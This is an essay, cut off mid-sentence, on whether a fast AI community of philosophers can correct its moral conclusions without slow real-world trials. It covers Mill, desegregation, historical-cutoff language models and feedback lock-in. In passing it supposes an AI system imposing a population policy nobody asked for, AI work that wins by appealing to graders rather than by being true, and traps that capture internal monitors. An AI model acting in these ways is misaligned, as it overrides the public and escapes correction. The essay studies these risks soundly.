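Philosophers who can explain away all of others' complaints sometimes find that they can't live by their own view. John Stuart Mill grew up on Jeremy Bentham's philosophy, fell into a depression at twenty, and came out of it with a different idea of how to live. He later wrote in *On Liberty* that the worth of different ways of life should be "proved practically, when any one thinks fit to try them" (quoted in Lee, *Experiments in Living*).

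If Mill was right, some philosophical mistakes become apparent only when people act on them, and acting takes no less time at k = 1,000. Others think philosophers need only thought, so a fast community can do without the physical world.

### Trying out a view

Suppose some friends come to believe that white lies are always wrong. A psychologist could run an ordinary empirical test of how often an unwelcome truth hurts the person who hears it. People who disagree about lying could all accept the result and still disagree.

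Popper and Hänni (2023), in *Moral Experiments*, describe a different kind of test, the moral experiment, in which the main evidence for or against a moral claim is the experimenter's own moral intuition afterwards. In their example, your friend Alice asks how she looks in an unflattering new dress. You would normally lie, but this time you tell her the truth, expecting to feel that you have done her a small wrong. She is a little hurt, thanks you and changes, as you predicted, but you don't feel that you have wronged her. You have learned nothing new about Alice, but you may now be less confident that you ought to lie in such cases.

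In an experiment in living, people adopt a way of life or an institution based on some view of what is good or right, and find out over time whether they can live with it. The friends might tell each other only the truth for a year, and learn what happens when nobody lies and whether they still want to live that way. Popper and Hänni consider experiments in living largely empirical and usually wider in scale than moral experiments, but admit the line isn't sharp. A year of honesty, for example, would include many moments like the one with the dress.

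The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people should test all their value judgments by acting on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* roughly paraphrases such a judgment as "try it, you'll like it". For example, a woman who can't digest lactose loves ice cream until she works out that it gives her stomach aches. She then judges that lactose-free ice cream would be better, and tests this by eating some. On Dewey's view, argument alone can at best make a value judgment plausible enough to be worth trying. Because people can like things that are bad, it matters that Dewey wanted them to consider the consequences for everyone. A bully's enjoyment wouldn't be enough to show that bullying is good.

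### Mill's breakdown

Bentham held that pleasures don't differ in kind. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* explains that he also thought the connection between a pleasure and its object was arbitrary. If so, a teacher should be able to attach a child's pleasure to anything, including the good of humanity. Mill's father believed education should do this, and he educated his son himself.

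Mill first read Bentham in the winter of 1821 and decided to become a reformer of the world, and for several years this goal seemed to make him happy. Then, in the autumn of 1826, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted happened at that instant. In *Autobiography*, he recalls that he had to answer no, and that he "seemed to have nothing left to live for". His favorite books no longer moved him. About half a year later, he wept over a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, in which a boy promises to take his dead father's place in the family, and he began to recover. Wordsworth's poems helped him further in 1828.

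Mill concluded that his upbringing had used praise and blame to create an artificial link between his pleasure and the good of humanity, and that his training in analysis had then broken that link. He had heard before that analysis wears away feelings, but it took a depression to convince him.

Anderson's *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (1991) treats Mill's life as a test of Bentham's account of the good. Schliesser's *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024) quotes her standard for such a test. A conception of the good should give a person a self-understanding she finds compelling and explain both her crisis and her recovery. Bentham's account did badly by this standard because it offered Mill no remedy for his crisis. Mill came to think that people must cultivate their feelings as well as their reasoning, and Anderson reads him as defending a hierarchy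 of goods on the basis of experience.

This was a single case, with nothing to compare it to. Mill had a job at the East India Company and was editing a five-volume work by Bentham, so exhaustion may have contributed. He also thought he wouldn't have got into such a state if he had loved anyone enough to confide in them. He never stopped believing that happiness is the end of life, but he concluded that people reach it by aiming at something else. A utilitarian could accept all this and teach children to love poetry. The breakdown therefore counts against Bentham's psychology and James Mill's teaching methods more than against the claim that happiness is the only good.

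The question that started Mill's crisis was a thought experiment he could have tried in 1822. He would presumably have said yes then, because he was enjoying his work. However fast a community deliberated, it couldn't have got his later answer of no any sooner.

### Agreement after the fact

Mill could test a view of his own happiness on himself, but testing a view of how people should treat each other requires other people to take part. In 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. Fuerstein points out in *Democratic Experiments* that the ruling took effect against massive opposition, which faded only over many years. Supporters of desegregation had already argued for it without convincing much of the public. The change came before most people agreed with it, and seems to have helped persuade them.

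Drawing on Dewey, Fuerstein argues that people's moral feelings about a group depend on how they meet its members. Segregation kept white and Black Americans from meeting as equals, so white people judged proposals to end segregation with feelings that segregation had shaped. Further argument or imagination couldn't easily correct this, because both relied on the same feelings. Integrated schools changed how people met, which gave them a chance to form more accurate and sympathetic views of each other. Fuerstein cites studies in which friendships between groups tended to reduce hostile attitudes, and school integration reduced implicit bias (prejudice that people don't notice in themselves).

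Anderson emphasizes false predictions more than Fuerstein does, such as the belief that freed slaves wouldn't work without coercion. Fuerstein thinks experience also educates the emotions. The difference matters for software, because a system could learn from one good report that a prediction had failed, while the white parents in Fuerstein's account had to change how they felt about other people's children.

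Fuerstein considers an alternative history in which a movement imposes even harsher segregation, which people might also have got used to. If people come to approve of whatever they live under, their approval is worthless as evidence. He replies that democracies tend to undo harmful changes, because at least some of the people harmed will recognize the injustice, explain it to others and organize, and that good changes tend to last, because they improve the public's understanding of the people who benefit.

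He admits that neither tendency is guaranteed. Segregation lasted for decades in a country that held elections, partly because many of its victims couldn't vote. White approval of integrated schools is weak evidence by itself, but better when Black families approve too. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson 2023) counts reducing bias and experimenting with how people live among the processes that make a change more likely to be progress.

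None of this happens at machine speed, and Fuerstein says that such changes in belief often take several generations. He calls *Brown* a democratic experiment because an aggrieved group used the powers that a democracy gives its citizens. Black families brought the case themselves, and opponents of the ruling could still speak, vote and sue. *Brown* is therefore a poor precedent for a fast community that wants to act first and let the public agree later. If an AI system imposed a population policy nobody had asked for, the policy would not be democratic in Fuerstein's sense.

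### What thought can do alone

Bentham's Bulldog gives the main argument for expecting philosophy to speed up. It has two premises:

1. Philosophy is mostly a priori, so philosophers seldom need physical experiments to find the right answer.
2. Once there are very many capable AI systems, the main thing holding research back will be its dependence on the physical world.

It follows that AI systems could make progress in philosophy faster than in empirical subjects. Bentham's Bulldog adds that this doesn't show they would be any good at philosophy.

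The second premise is plausible, but the first treats two claims as one. It may be possible in principle to know a truth by thought alone, although fallible thinkers still need experience to notice their mistakes. Popper and Hänni point out that children learn arithmetic by counting on their fingers, and nobody concludes that arithmetic is about fingers. The argument for speed therefore requires that philosophers can both find answers and catch their mistakes without experience. Whether they can seems to depend on the question.

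Bentham's Bulldog uses Newcomb's problem as an example. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected you to take it alone, and nothing if she expected you to take both. If she is right 99 percent of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But by the time you choose, the million is either there or not, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more in either case.

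A casino could run this game for a year and confirm the averages. Nobody would change sides, because people who favor taking both boxes already accept the averages and say the predictor is rewarding irrational choices. Experience could show whether such predictors exist and whether people can stick to one policy when real money is at stake, but not which choice is rational. The first premise therefore looks right on this question.

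In population ethics, experience can correct what people imagine. Someone who finds Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion repugnant may be imagining miserable lives, and a person whose life is barely worth living could tell her that it isn't miserable. But nobody experiences ten trillion such lives, so nobody can report from experience whether they are better or worse than ten billion good ones.

Ordinary moral experience can't decide between totalism and critical-level views either. Critical-level views subtract the threshold once for each person, so when a decision doesn't change the number of people, they subtract the same amount from every option and rank the options as totalism does. The results of a city's school reform therefore can't show which view is correct. If a country adopts a policy of having more children, people can observe how well those children live, but totalists and their critics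 could agree on every detail of the children's lives and still disagree about whether adding them was good.

Experience can teach us about the value of autonomy. Suppose people let an AI adviser choose their jobs and homes for a year, and the adviser chooses better than they would have. Some may be surprised by how much they miss choosing. That would be some evidence that autonomy matters apart from its results, although a utilitarian could say that missing it is just another form of unhappiness.

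It is harder to know what to conclude when people who live under a philosophical scheme are content with it. In the early nineteenth century, the manufacturer Robert Owen ran the mill village of New Lanark as what he called an experiment, housing, educating and disciplining the workers. Schliesser notes that it was very profitable, but also that Owen taught the villagers his principles from an early age and published no data. People taught since childhood to be content with paternalism can't easily tell us whether they have lost anything. Mill's upbringing was also designed to make him content with it, so its failure is better evidence than its success would have been.

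Experience could mislead people about digital minds, meaning software that might be conscious. People who worked with such software for years would probably grow fond of it. In Fuerstein's account, contact improved white people's judgment because Black people had the feelings and abilities that segregation had hidden. Software might win the same sympathy by the way it talks, whether or not it feels anything. Living with digital minds couldn't show whether they were conscious, though it could still expose practical problems with a policy. For example, if every digital mind had a vote, one could make a thousand copies of itself before an election.

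Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if some philosophical problems require a conscious thinker, people could build conscious AI systems to work on them. The designers would first need to know which systems are conscious, and that is one of the questions they would want answered.

So the first premise holds up well for Newcomb's problem and for the central comparison in population ethics. A fast community loses little by ignoring real-world consequences in these cases, but only because those consequences could not correct its views at any speed. They can correct views about autonomy, and the community would miss that correction by moving on before anyone had lived with the results.

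### Ideas that spread because people like them

Practical life may also improve philosophers' thinking without testing their conclusions one by one. One critic, who likens the Long Reflection to a great stagnation, fears that a society that stopped growing and competing in order to reflect would get worse at reflecting. A tribe with badly mistaken beliefs eventually can't hunt, and a firm that misjudges its customers loses money. These pressures give people information, reward them for using it, and remove those who don't.

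The critic thinks ideas spread and compete somewhat as genes do. An idea can spread because it helps its believers survive or prosper, but also because it is fun to believe, makes them look good, or brings shame on doubters. Without war, growth or expansion, the practical advantages matter less, but the social ones matter as much as ever. People would still try to choose ideas rationally, but the critic doubts that this would be enough. In a society without growth, people could get richer only at each other's expense, so they would have more reason to produce moral arguments for why they deserve a larger share.

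Whether practical tests can correct a falsehood depends on how much discussion happens between them. Suppose an appealing falsehood gains 5 percent in followers relative to a duller truth in each round of discussion, and each practical test halves its relative following. With ten rounds between tests, its relative following grows by about 63 percent and then halves, ending about 19 percent below where it started. With 15 or more rounds, it grows overall. If discussion becomes a thousand times faster than in the ten-round case and the tests don't speed up, there are 10,000 rounds between tests, and nearly everybody will believe the falsehood long before the next one. This assumes that nobody inside the community can tell that it is false.

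A Deep Reflection wouldn't require the economy to stop, but the outside world would seem almost frozen from inside a system running at k = 1,000. Ideas can spread among AI philosophers because they are appealing, even if the philosophers don't care about looking good. On the escalating ladder, for example, work that appeals to the graders wins whether or not it's true.

One objection to the stagnation argument is that practical success teaches people how the world is, and they can't derive from that alone how it ought to be. An army can win every battle while fighting for a terrible cause. The critic replies that some moral truths may be closely tied to facts, since it is hard to say what makes freedom or love valuable without knowing what happens to people who have them. The critic finds a second reply more compelling, which is that practical work trains people to follow a chain of logic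 and take new arguments seriously, and raises the status of those who do. Moral philosophers can then draw on the same habits.

The point about habits is sensible, but software could practice careful reasoning on mathematics and engineering, so it gives no reason for philosophy itself to wait for real-world consequences. The point about facts applies to autonomy but barely to Newcomb's problem. Practical pressure can also favor false moral views, because competition removes ideas that harm the people who hold them much faster than ideas that harm others. The slave trade flourished under commercial competition, and traders who treated captives as property made money from it.

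MacAskill has suggested that fairly free migration could supply some evidence during a Long Reflection, because people tend to leave worse societies for better ones. The critic agrees that moving is a credible signal, but describes a case in which it misleads. One society raises many children, and another raises none and is slightly happier as a result. If the children move to the happier society when they grow up, that society looks better in the migration figures, even though it would die out without the other.

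### Situations nobody has lived through

In the comments under Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a reader argues that people have "ethical data" only about what they have experienced, individually or as a society. Judging a very unfamiliar situation is like extending a trend line far beyond the points on a graph. The reader describes a high school student who is sure she wants to be a doctor, because her parents would be proud of her. She trains for more than ten years, starts work, and finds within a month that she hates it, but she can still change careers. If humanity decided it values happiness and sent out probes to convert the universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to be as happy as possible, the people who made that choice couldn't discover their mistake, because the probes would have converted them too.

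The reader recommends "inching forward a bit, seeing what happens", then deliberating about the next step. Popper and Hänni give an example in which gathering moral information first is worthwhile. A person is evenly divided between two moral theories, and living by the right one is worth a million units more than living by the wrong one. For 100 units she can take a class in which she butchers a chicken, and they stipulate that this will show her which theory is correct. If she tosses a coin instead, she'll be wrong half the time, so the class is worth half a million units to her, minus the fee. Even if the class only raised her chance of choosing correctly from 50 to 51 percent, it would be worth 10,000 units, 100 times the fee.

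By this reasoning, a community that plans to reshape the universe should be willing to wait a long time for the results of a trial in one city. But the trial may harm people outside the community. Popper and Hänni acknowledge that someone who tests whether an act is wrong by doing it may already have done wrong by the time they find out. Mill would let society forbid an experiment in living that harmed others. A city's children can't get their school years back if a new theory of welfare turns out badly. Trials can also share a flaw, for instance if ten cities try the theory and all ask only the parents how it went.

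Another participant in the discussion doubts that people have "true values" about unfamiliar situations. On this view, people extend their values as they go, and can legitimately do so in more than one way. There would then be no existing answer for the hedonium planners to look up in advance. But experience would still matter if people form their values partly by living in new situations.

### Simulated consequences

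A fast community might avoid waiting for real-world results by simulating them. Imagining a case is a simple form of simulation, but people don't always act as they imagine they would. Popper and Hänni cite a 2018 experiment in which participants believed they were choosing between letting five mice get an electric shock and redirecting it to one mouse. They were more willing to redirect the shock than people who considered the case only hypothetically. A small virtual-reality study found a similar difference. Popper and Hänni suggest that people think less hard about imaginary cases because they can stop at any time without anyone getting hurt. The experiments don't show whether the real or the imagined judgment was better.

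A computer model can keep track of far more than a person can imagine, but its results depend on its assumptions. Suppose an official in 1954 simulates twenty years of desegregated schools, starting with 80 percent of white parents opposed. Opposition falls to 29 percent if she assumes that contact between the races reduces it by 5 percent of its current level each year, but rises to 98 percent if she assumes that contact increases it by 1 percent of its current level each year. Supporters and opponents of segregation disagreed about the effect of contact, so each side could have run the model with its own assumption and gotten a result that supported its view.

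The official could instead look for a place where Black and white children already went to school together, and measure the effect of contact there. Her simulation would then be much better, but the correction would have come from those measurements. The program could still be very useful for deciding what to measure. By running it thousands of times with different assumptions, she might discover that the results depend almost entirely on the effect of contact and hardly at all on the cost of new buses.

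Mill's friends would have had the same difficulty. A follower of Bentham who simulated Mill's life in 1821 would have used the psychology he believed, in which strong early associations last. The simulated Mill would still have been a cheerful reformer at the end of 1826. A language model today would probably do better because it was trained on accounts of Mill's breakdown, but those accounts exist only because Mill lived through it and wrote it down.

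The choice of what to record can also settle the answer in advance. If a simulation of the AI adviser records only how happy people are, it can't show that they lost something else when they stopped choosing for themselves. The designer can add a score for autonomy, but then she has to decide how much happiness autonomy is worth, which is what she wanted to find out.

Popper and Hänni accept that a perfect simulation might replace a real experiment, but they add that the best simulation of a conscious person might itself be a conscious person. If so, the community could speed up an experiment in living, but it would owe the simulated people roughly what it owes anyone else it experiments on. If the simulated people aren't conscious, their reactions have to come from either the designer's theory or records of people in other situations.

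The designers would also need a way to tell whether the simulation was accurate. They could test it on past events, such as desegregation, and if it predicted many of them well, it would deserve some trust in similar cases. But they would have no past results against which to check its predictions about a way of life that nobody has tried. To confirm its predictions about the first twenty years of a new school policy, they would have to run schools under that policy for twenty years.

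## Noticing and replacing the corrections that speed removes

A fast community that doesn't want to run schools for twenty years to test an argument can trust its simulation and move on to the next question. Nothing will seem to have gone wrong, because skipping a necessary trial produces no visible error. The community's designer has to notice which corrections it has lost before she can look for replacements.

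### No error message

Suppose a community publishes 1,000 conclusions a year and withdraws 50 of them because of letters from outside. Then an administrator stops forwarding the letters. Critics inside the community still attack every draft and authors still answer them, but withdrawals fall to zero. Agreement may even rise, because nobody reads the letters that used to cause doubts. Anyone who judges the community by how rarely it withdraws conclusions will think it has improved.

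The designer can measure what the letters contributed by still sending 60 of the year's conclusions, chosen at random, to outsiders. If outsiders would overturn 5 percent of all the conclusions, the chance that they overturn at least one of the 60 is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent. So if all 60 survive, outsiders would probably overturn less than 5 percent of the year's conclusions.

This takes much less work than checking everything, but it counts only the errors that outsiders can spot in the time she gives them. A school policy that does harm only after twenty years, for example, would pass a one-year check. A low average error rate is also not very reassuring if the one bad conclusion in a thousand is the one people use to reshape the universe.

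She could also plant errors and see who catches them, as researchers have done with AI reviewers of astrophysics papers. That works for false citations and invalid steps in an argument, but to plant a false moral premise, she would have to know which moral premises are false.

### Dai's case for leaving the process alone

Wei Dai doubts that people understand their own ways of improving well enough to rebuild them. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, posted on 24 July 2026, proposes the correction in its title as an alternative to both a pause in AI development and Ord's Long Reflection. Dai thinks the word "reflection" suggests that people mainly lack time to think, a problem AI systems could fix by thinking for them. In Dai's view, the problem is people themselves, who have no workable moral framework and are bad at philosophy without realizing it. Flattery and plausible philosophical arguments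 easily lead them astray, and much of their moral life is a competition for status that discourages careful thought. They also don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to fix many of these flaws even in principle.

Yet people have "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress" over a very long time. Dai mainly hopes to preserve the environment in which this happened, without giving anyone the power to derail it permanently. If nobody knows how the progress came about, we can't tell which features of the environment it needed. In every past case, people argued at roughly the speed they lived, and running a community at k = 1,000 would remove that feature.

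This reasoning would have counted against many changes that most people now welcome, including printing, which also altered the conditions of debate before anyone understood them. Dai could reply that printing left the arguing to people, who could still notice when something had gone wrong. Dai's argument gives a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that slow debate was one of the things that mattered.

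Some commenters on Dai's post think they can explain the progress. One says that machines made it cheap to do without slaves, and that video made it rewarding for public figures to look moral. This commenter thinks most of the improvement is for show, and points to how people treat animals. The explanation fits the British sugar boycott badly, since those families made sacrifices for their principles long before anyone could film them. Another commenter credits a network of people with different blind spots who point out each other's errors, and worries that a few very prolific AI systems would dominate it.

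A designer should worry about wealth and publicity if the first reader is right, and about variety if the second is. As long as several explanations remain plausible, Dai has a good case for preserving more conditions than any one of them requires.

### Traps that close in eighteen days

Ord replied that he sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He is more hopeful than Dai, because people have made great progress over three thousand years, often when very few of them were free to think about such questions. He thinks the process should succeed if people remove the traps it could get stuck in and then give it long enough, ideally thousands of years. He would avoid giving it a formal structure, since that might create new traps. He expects traps to be "slow moving enough" that people can learn about them and avoid them along the way.

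Ord is discussing human reflection before superintelligence exists, with help from narrower tools such as theorem provers. He makes no claim about machine speed, and it isn't obvious that his point carries over. Suppose that at human pace one school of thought takes 50 years to capture a discipline by hiring only its own supporters, and that an attentive historian could notice after ten. That leaves 40 years to respond. At k = 1,000, the first signs appear after about four days and the capture is complete after about 18, so a supervisor who reads a monthly report finds out only afterwards.

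AI monitors inside the system would speed up too, so 40 years of deliberation would still give them plenty of time. Ord's expectation may therefore hold for traps that an insider can recognize. It looks much weaker for traps that change the monitors along with everyone else, or that only an outsider would recognize.

Unlike the historian, the designer can save a copy of the whole community every day and restart it from an earlier one, so a trap needn't be permanent if nobody has acted on its conclusions. But she has no reason to go back until she suspects that something is wrong.

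Dai and Ord also disagree about the order of events. Ord would first make humanity safe from other disasters and then reflect. Dai thinks that people can't secure the future until the correction is largely finished, partly because collective overconfidence might lead them to stop correcting too early. A fast system would add to the temptation to stop, because after one year at k = 1,000 its owners could say that it had already reflected for a millennium.

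### A model that stops in 1913

An experiment with historical texts could test how much a closed community can correct by itself. The designer trains language models only on texts from before a certain date, lets many copies deliberate for the equivalent of a century, and checks whether they reach the moral corrections that people made later. A second community of the same models also receives real news from the following years, such as petitions, revolts and the results of reforms. If only the second community makes the corrections, the news probably mattered. If both do, Anderson and others may have overestimated how much people needed to hear from outside.

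In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to turn moral history into a test for AI. They adapted Meta's Llama 3 models to texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and used 5,104 questions to describe each model's values with 19 scores. In the PG-Predict task, an algorithm learns people's preferences century by century and has to produce a model whose values resemble those of later centuries. Some algorithms adopted each century's preferences, and others extended the trend. Extending the trend scored higher with one training method, 29.5 to 23.3, but slightly lower with the other, 31.3 to 31.7. The highest score overall was the 31.7 achieved by adopting each century's preferences.

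The researchers call these results exploratory. Neither kind of algorithm deliberates, since extending a trend requires no reasons. Llama 3 had also learned about the abolition of slavery before being adapted to the eighteenth century, so it couldn't show whether a community would come to reject slavery on its own.

Telling a modern model to forget doesn't solve this. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, compares such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who can't forget that the Second World War followed. Their Zurich group instead trained the Ranke-4B models (2025) from scratch, each on texts from before a cut-off date between 1913 and 1946.

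Larger models came out in 2026. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one with 13 billion weights, trained on English texts published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes another with 7 billion. Researchers have also built models in other languages, including a classical Chinese model (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026) and models of pre-1918 Polish (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026).

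These models reproduce the prejudices of their sources, so they are a suitable starting point for the test. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one of the Polish models continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper. A larger one imitated a population study and made up the figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and, within three lines, 82,000 for the whole province. A second copy could catch that contradiction without any news from after 1918. It would probably have more trouble with the tavern-keeper stereotype, which was common at the time and contradicts nothing else on the page.

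So far nobody seems to have tested whether such models give up these views when allowed to deliberate. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used talkie to study living people instead. In the study, 240 people chatted with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted its moral judgments. Those who chatted with talkie became less inclined to think the past was more moral than the present. The researchers warn that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed.

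A model might fail the test because it is too weak. On a set of easy science questions, the 1913 model scored 43 percent and talkie 56, while a much smaller modern model scored 77. Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie, which has the same design but was trained on web text. A designer could ask the twin to improve some arguments. If it can't improve them either, talkie's failure would be little evidence about 1930.

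### Hindsight and the answer key

Success would be hard to interpret too, because later text gets into the training data. Old books contain footnotes by modern editors, and libraries record the wrong dates. One version of talkie could identify Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the largest version could give some information about the United Nations. The 1913 model was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even 0.01 percent of that would be 5.4 million tokens of later writing, or roughly fifty books.

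More hindsight can enter when developers teach a model to converse. Levine and colleagues had a current Claude model grade talkie's answers during training, and they admit that this shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically. A grader trained on recent texts might reward recent morals. Luo and colleagues limit each of their model's training answers to words from its historical source passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". That seems safer, though Claude wrote some of the questions.

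They also look for leaks by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Models with a cut-off tend to assign lower probabilities to later events, while a modern Llama model assigns similar probabilities across the whole period. Moral hindsight is harder to detect this way, because people were already writing that slavery is wrong before 1787. For the same reason, a model that comes to condemn slavery may only have adopted a position that was already in its training texts. The designer would have to record how often the model took that position before it deliberated.

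A completely clean model would still need somebody to score it. If the scorer uses present opinion as the answer key, a community that concludes that eating meat is a terrible crime gets a low mark, even though it may be ahead of everyone alive. Later opinion isn't always better, either. In 1913 many educated people supported eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and the movement grew in influence before Nazi crimes discredited it. A closed community that started in 1913 might argue its way to stronger support for eugenics, and a scorer in 1925 could have called that progress.

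The designer can avoid part of this problem by scoring the factual predictions behind moral views. For example, defenders of slavery predicted that freed slaves wouldn't work without coercion, which turned out to be false. She could test whether a community with an early cut-off comes to doubt that prediction. This method doesn't cover disagreements that involve no prediction, such as the one over totalism.

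Who wrote the texts also matters. Göttlich and colleagues pass on a warning that models of the past inherit the inequalities of the archives, since some people's writings survived and others' didn't. Almost 98 percent of the 1913 model's training text comes from one collection of books in Harvard's library, and slaves wrote few of those books. If a closed community failed to condemn slavery, it might be because reasoning can't replace the slaves' objections, or because the library contained too few of those objections to reason about.

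### Counting the same evidence twice

Outsiders can correct a community only if they don't already share its errors, and people who consult an AI system every day may come to share them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this process with a group of people and one AI who all try to estimate a number, such as the share of pupils helped by a new school policy. Each person keeps making rough measurements of their own. The AI learns from everyone's current beliefs and broadcasts a summary, which people treat as independent evidence although their own beliefs went into it. They become too confident, the AI learns from their inflated confidence, and the loop repeats.

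Let N be the number of participants, including the AI. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight of λ₁ compared with its own evidence, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. Each trip around the loop multiplies the echo of an old measurement by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If this product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually approaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a false estimate. With 100 people, one AI and both weights at 0.1, the product is exactly 1.

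With a product of 0.9, an echo shrinks to 35 percent of its original size after ten trips. With a product of 1.1, it grows to 2.6 times its original size after ten trips and almost 14,000 times after a hundred. People keep adding outside evidence from new measurements, but at a steady rate, so it can't catch up with echoes that grow exponentially. A faster loop would make this worse by fitting more trips between measurements. Qiu and colleagues add that people may trust an opinion less when it comes from a bigger crowd, so a large group won't necessarily cross the threshold.

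They also simulated the loop with 100 agents running on a small language model. The agents held opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young, and consulted an AI "authority" that summarized all their opinions. On every topic, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. In one case, the agents began deeply divided, with an average opinion near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly all of them were at about 0.9. But the researchers set how much the agents trusted the authority, so the simulation is better evidence of the effects of that trust than of how much real people would trust such an AI.

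To get evidence about real people, the researchers analyzed a year of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT, measuring how varied the moral, political and religious ideas were in users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, updates appeared to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

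Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. People may write to a chatbot about fewer subjects without coming to agree with each other. Still, the model suggests an easy precaution. Outside reviewers should write down their own view before they read the system's, and the designer should count that first view separately.

### Letting adoption stay slow

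One remedy is to let the system think fast while people act slowly. The AI philosophers might finish a theory of welfare in a week. One school would then try it for a year, then a city, then the country, and people would agree before each stage on what would make them stop. A reader of Dai's post thinks self-correction should work by default as long as errors stay "small and slow enough" for trial and error. Another reader would start with changes that hardly anyone considers wrong, such as ending poverty, and avoid pushing any set of values to its limit. Ord would delay only radical choices, such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy, until people know that the risk is low or unavoidable.

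Trials can't keep up with the system. If a country can run 50 trials a year and the system proposes 5,000 policies, testing them all would take 100 years. Most of them may be too minor to need a trial, but somebody has to decide which ones do. If people leave that decision to the system, it controls which of its own proposals are tested.

Competition may be a more serious obstacle. Suppose two countries receive the same plan for a tax reform that would raise national income by 2 percent. If one adopts it immediately while the other spends five years on trials, the first gains about 10 percent of a year's income. If the reform is a mistake, the government that rushed may have left office before anyone finds out. Both governments might prefer that everyone wait, but neither wants to wait alone. They could sign an agreement to wait, and each could see whether the other had changed its taxes.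 Companies would find it much harder to see whether a rival had built an untested moral theory into its software.

Some policies can't be undone even if people adopt them in stages. A country that accepts totalism and encourages people to have more children can repeal the policy, but the children will already exist. Those children, who owe their lives to the policy, will also help decide whether it was a mistake.

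### A record of checks

The designer can make a missing check visible by recording, for every conclusion, which checks it has passed. An entry for the new theory of welfare and the school policy based on it might look like this:

| Check | Theory of welfare | School policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh copies rebuilt the argument | Yes | Yes |
| Models from other companies attacked it | Yes | Yes |
| Pupils and parents commented | No | 40 of 900 families |
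| People tried it | No | One school, for eight months |

A reader can see at once that the theory has never been tested against anything outside the software. The record should also list which conclusions depend on which others, because the more conclusions a new one relies on, the more likely it is that at least one hasn't passed its outside checks. If each conclusion independently has a 90 percent chance of having passed, and a new one relies on 20 of them, the chance that all 20 have passed is only about 12 percent.

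The record would be most useful when a check fails. If the school reports that the policy makes children miserable, the designer can use it to find everything that relied on the same theory, instead of searching through decades of deliberation.

But a "yes" shows only that a check took place. A parent who skimmed the system's summary counts the same as one who spent a month in the classroom. Once people need a full row to get a policy approved, they have a reason to choose the parents who are easiest to please. The designer can make this harder by recording what each reviewer believed beforehand, what they read, and how many planted errors they caught.

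It is also unclear what to do about boxes that will always be empty. For example, no trial can show whether totalism is true. If people could act only on conclusions with a full row, they could not adopt any policy that depends on population ethics, including, perhaps, the policy of ignoring it. Allowing exceptions would encourage people to argue that their own untested theory deserves one. People may also get used to seeing empty boxes as the backlog of reviews grows.

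### Choosing reasoners on questions with answers

Carl Shulman's plan is to test AI systems on questions with known answers, then trust the best of them on philosophy. This would ease the backlog, because people would check the reasoners instead of every conclusion. As Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan, each system would follow its own "epistemic constitution", a general approach to reasoning. One constitution might start from intuitions about particular cases and another from broad principles. They might also differ in how they generalize from empirical evidence to subjects that have none.

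The plan works only if skill transfers from the questions people can check to those they can't. Evolution offers some evidence that it does. People were never selected for answering Newcomb's problem correctly, but they evolved a general ability to reason, which they could then apply to philosophy. However, careful reflection may only make a system's beliefs consistent, so that a system with mistaken starting points ends up with a consistent set of mistakes. Bentham's Bulldog also allows that good reasoning about the physical world may largely consist of finding simple theories that fit the data. A preference for simplicity that works well in physics could then favor totalism for no good reason.

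The benefit depends on the correlation between skill at the tests and skill at philosophy. Suppose a developer tests 100 systems, and both kinds of skill follow bell curves. The best of the 100 should score about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the tests. If the correlation is 0.6, its skill at philosophy should be about 1.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is zero, choosing that system is no better than choosing one at random. Nobody can calculate the correlation without knowing how well the systems do at philosophy, and the developer needed the plan because they didn't know that.

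Models with early cut-off dates might provide a rough estimate. A developer could give different constitutions to copies of a model with a 1913 cut-off, then see whether the copies that do best on checkable questions also make more of the moral corrections that came later. This test would have all the same problems with leaks and present opinion, but its results could at least count against the plan, for instance if the best forecasters were also the most supportive of eugenics.

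Historical models would also save time in checking forecasts. Unlike a proof, which a computer can check in seconds, a twenty-year forecast takes twenty years to check. But a model trained on text up to 1930 can forecast 1950, and a developer can mark its answers the same day, as long as no later text has leaked into the training data.

### Helping people keep up

The remaining approach is to speed up the people. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, review tools that might help. Some software rephrases angry messages between opponents. The "Habermas Machine" drafts and revises statements that a divided group might accept, while trying to preserve the minority's criticisms. Other programs question a person about her own principles. The researchers' own prototype, CONSIDER, argues with one user at a time from an opposing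 moral view.

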